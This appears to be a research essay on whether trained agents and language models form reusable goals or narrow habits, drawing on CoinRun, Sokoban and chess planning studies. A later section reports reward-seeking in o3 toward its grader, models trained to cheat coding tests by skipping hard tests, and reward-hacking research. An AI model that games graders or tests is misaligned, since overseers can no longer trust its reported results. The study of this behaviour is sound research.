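The CoinRun agent's apparent goal resembles "always go north", the short policy that pursues nothing. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. This rules out "reach the wall" as the goal, but it fits both a goal of getting as far right as possible and a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. A level where the agent had to walk a long way left before it could progress would distinguish the two. The maze is better evidence of a goal because the route to a fixed corner often turns away from it, so holding one direction is not enough to get there.

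At the same wall, the agent's movements also conflicted with its estimates of reward. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor continued through the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. If the actor and critic had both used a single stored goal, we would expect them to agree.

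In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. "Collect keys" describes this behaviour well, but the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had. That looks more like an attraction to key-shaped images than a plan to own keys, but a planner could do the same if it mistook the pictures for uncollected keys.

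The length of a goal in English is a poor guide to what a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short, so the preference for colour must come from the network, its training or the images.

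Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate whether a path shows a goal, using two probabilities. The first, p_agt, is the probability that an agent with a goal would take the path, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev, is the probability that a plain policy, which chooses actions without reference to any goal, would take the path, averaged over such policies. They tried this on paths in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a less surprising path.

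| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the path shows a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and target are where they were in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| The target moves and the agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| The start moves and the agent gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| The agent reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Any of the three agents below could have produced the path in the top row, including the one that had only memorised a route. Before anything moved, the calculation incorrectly gave a probability close to 1 that this agent had a goal. The extrapolation argument fails in this small example because a goal explained the observed behaviour far better than a plain policy did, yet the agent carried no goal into the new situation. The calculation works well once the surroundings change, but it quickly becomes impractical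 in large environments and requires a prior over goals that is hard to choose.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Langosco and colleagues worked mainly from behaviour, but one can also check whether a trained agent plans by looking for the plan inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each level has four boxes on an 8 by 8 grid, and a careless push can make it impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps.

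The agent is model-free: its designers gave it neither an explicit world model nor a planner. It is a recurrent network whose three layers run three times before each move, and it learned from 250 million moves. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict what the agent would do later. One kind of probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or that the agent would never do so. Each of these probes had only 160 weights (32 activity values times five possible answers), so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Similar probes given the raw board did far worse.

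The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first planned a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by altering these plans, so the plans helped determine what it did. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

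This is good evidence that training can produce something like a search when nobody has built one in. It also fits the earlier point that a recurrent network can repeat a planning step without extra weights.

Changing a plan shows that the agent follows its plans, but it is weaker evidence that the agent has a goal that could be exchanged for another. The targets are visible on the board, and the agent builds its plans from them. The result doesn't show that the agent could use the same planning process to keep the boxes off the targets. The goal of getting the boxes onto the targets may be built into the way the network forms plans, with no separate part that stores it.

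We also don't know how much of the agent's play depends on planning. The decoded plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow in an otherwise complete path. Some moves may come from local habits that fill such gaps, and we can't tell how common such moves are from a set of convincing examples.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess network Leela Chess Zero can choose a move in a single pass, without explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether it considers later moves internally. They selected tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. They then replaced parts of the network's internal activity and measured how much this reduced the odds of the correct move. Replacing the activity at squares where later moves in the line would land had unusually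 large effects, so the network must have been using information about those moves to choose the current one.

Jenner and colleagues conclude that look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions. They tested only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it considers several lines. Cruz also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for each future move. In the same study, its look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

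Even when the network looks ahead, its habits can decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails in these positions or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". A network can therefore contain a working planner and still play a move that the planner doesn't support. An observer who saw only the move might conclude that the network couldn't find the better one, or that it wasn't trying to win.

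Nobody has worked out what share of Leela's moves comes from look-ahead rather than stored heuristics. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely, so their results can't be used to estimate the average share in ordinary games. They also point out that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Explicit search still added nearly 1,600 rating points to the small chess network discussed earlier, so a single pass through that network was a poor substitute for search.

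### A language model and its grader

A language model faces too many kinds of situations for anyone to draw its plans on a board. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader, as in the tests on broken promises described earlier. Other tests in the same study better distinguish a goal from a habit because they concern trivial matters of coding style.

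For example, a programmer can write the same calculation in Python as a for-loop or as a compact expression called a list comprehension. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards comprehensions while some other authority prefers loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the difference between the copies as

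grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, other wants f),

where f is a feature such as using comprehensions and "rate" is how often the model's output has that feature. If the model ignored both authorities, the gap would be zero. A general liking for comprehensions would raise both rates and cancel out. The same calculation gives a gap of 78 percentage points for the late version's broken promises and 16 for the early version's.

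Across 14 coding evaluations, the average preference for the grader grew as reinforcement learning continued. The average preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This counts against the idea that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents or obeying authorities in general.

A habit learned in reinforcement learning could hardly explain the result, because the grader's preference for loops or comprehensions was invented and came from the documents. The model had to combine this new belief about the grader with an existing tendency to satisfy the grader. One would expect a reusable goal to work this way, with the tendency staying the same while the world model determines which actions it requires. The goal also has a short description conditional on the world model, because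 a model that already has a concept of its grader needs only a pointer to that concept.

Højmark and colleagues contrast this with a narrow heuristic for cheating, such as always adding a line that skips difficult tests. A model can follow that heuristic without considering its grader. They used a test about coding style to measure two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5. This was consistent with Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

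The models didn't always write down their reasons for acting. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may follow its grader in tasks that resemble its training and rely on other heuristics in ordinary conversation. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. This makes the result less useful for predicting behaviour in new situations, because we still need to know how far that range extends.

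The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the model's size, the length or variety of its training, or something peculiar to o3, and one failed replication isn't enough to determine which.

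Models also differ in how readily they turn examples into a general tendency. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 ways to cheat. The researchers had more trouble than expected getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a willingness to cheat from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS models generalised this willingness much more readily. So similar training may give one model a few narrow habits and another a broad motive. The length of the goal alone can't explain this difference, because the goal is the same for both.

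### Does varied training favour one reusable goal?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

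A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a training run has a million attempts and a model needs 1,000 to learn a useful habit for one environment. With ten environments, each gets 100,000 attempts, which is plenty. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 100, and the model learns none of the habits properly. A strategy that works in every environment can improve with all million attempts in both cases.

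In the similar toy model from "Risks from Learned Optimization", habits are at a disadvantage because they take up space, whereas here it is because each habit gets too little practice, even if the network has room for them all. Training could therefore favor a reusable goal even if it isn't short. Short rules are often reusable because a rule that mentions few local details tends to apply in more places, but "go right" is very short and fails when the coin is on the left.

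The basic mechanism is the same as in natural selection. If every attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in the average level of a trait:

change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and high reward tend to occur together. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the others. The average reward is 0.51 and the covariance is 0.009, so after one round the share of such attempts rises by 0.009/0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points. The equation doesn't include the length of the reasoning or of the goal behind it, so simplicity can matter only indirectly, for instance by affecting how often the trait occurs at the start.

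*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a second, irrelevant trait correlate with quality. Under the same reward function, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no available action had it. A trait can therefore become more common in training without being rewarded, which is another reason not to infer a goal directly from what a model does more often.

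Varied training also favours many things besides goals. Readers of *Physics of RL*, the toy model described earlier, pointed out that arithmetic generalises well across environments without being a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of planning and doing what the user asks. Which reusable strategy varied training favours depends on how much reward each one earns and how well it transfers.

Another reader suggested that reward-seeking might depend on local skills, since knowing what a grader rewards does little for a model that can't do the task. The toy model treats reward-seeking and local skills as separate, which its author acknowledges is unrealistic. A real model could have one reusable goal and still need thousands of heuristics to act on it. In that case, a new situation might leave its goal intact but make it much less competent.

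### An experiment that would vary both

As of early December 2026, no experiment appears to have varied the complexity of a goal independently of the complexity of the policy. The CoinRun study compared two goals in one game, and the Sokoban study examined one goal in one kind of puzzle. The following design, based on the maze example, could vary the two independently in small networks.

Each maze would contain two objects, drawn from 64 kinds, only one of which would carry a reward. For some networks, the reward would always be on the same kind of object. Naming one of 64 kinds takes 6 bits. For others, the rewarded object could be any of 32 randomly chosen kinds, and specifying that set takes about 61 bits. During training, the rewarded object would always be in the north-east corner. The rival goal, "go to the corner", takes 5 bits in both cases, so the experiment would lengthen the description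 of the intended goal by about 55 bits without changing the route to the object.

Policy complexity would vary separately. Half the networks in each group would train in mazes where "go east if you can, otherwise north" always leads to the corner. The other half would train in mazes with so many detours that no short list of rules is enough to reach it. Each of the resulting four groups would have 256 networks with different random starting weights, so the share of networks measured in any group would have a standard error of at most about three percentage points.

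After training, the researchers would move the rewarded object and test the network in a type of maze it had not seen, such as one where the shortest route begins with a move west. If the network reaches the object, it has carried over the intended goal and some ability to plan. If it reaches the old corner instead, it has carried over the rival goal. If it gets stuck, it probably relied on habits, though the researchers would have to check that it had enough layers for the route.

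The accounts of training predict different results for the four groups. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, lengthening the intended goal should make networks that pursue it extremely rare, whatever the mazes are like. If the goal's length matters only as a share of the network's capacity, 55 bits should make almost no difference. A bias against computation should produce more habits when planning takes many steps, regardless of the goal's length. If transfer between environments determines the outcome, the number of maze types should matter most, and the researchers could test this by increasing that number without increasing total training.

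The length of a goal's written description might not match how hard the goal is for the network to learn, because the network could find some sets of objects easier to recognise than others. The researchers would need to measure this difficulty in advance. They could take copies of a network that already knows how to move through mazes, teach each copy one of the goals in mazes where the goals require different actions, and record how many examples it needs. They would also have to make the objects equally conspicuous and keep the order of training the same, because Brown and Young found that both can affect which object an agent prefers. Without these controls, the experiment would have the same weakness as CoinRun, where the evidence that one goal was easier to learn was that the agent had learned it.

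Researchers would also need to look inside the networks. They could search for an internal plan, as in the Sokoban study, and then try to change which object it leads to. If a single edit redirected a network in every maze, the goal would be a separate part of the network, and it would make sense to compare its length with that of a rival goal. If different mazes required different edits, the short description of the goal would exist only in the observer's account of the behaviour.

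Researchers could run a similar test on language models. In the study of o3, the grader's invented preference could be stated in one sentence. Researchers could compare it with a preference that takes a page of unrelated rules, after checking that the model had learned both equally well. If the model refers to "what the grader wants", the grader gap should be about the same for both. If it has to store each preference as a separate goal, the gap should be smaller for the longer one.
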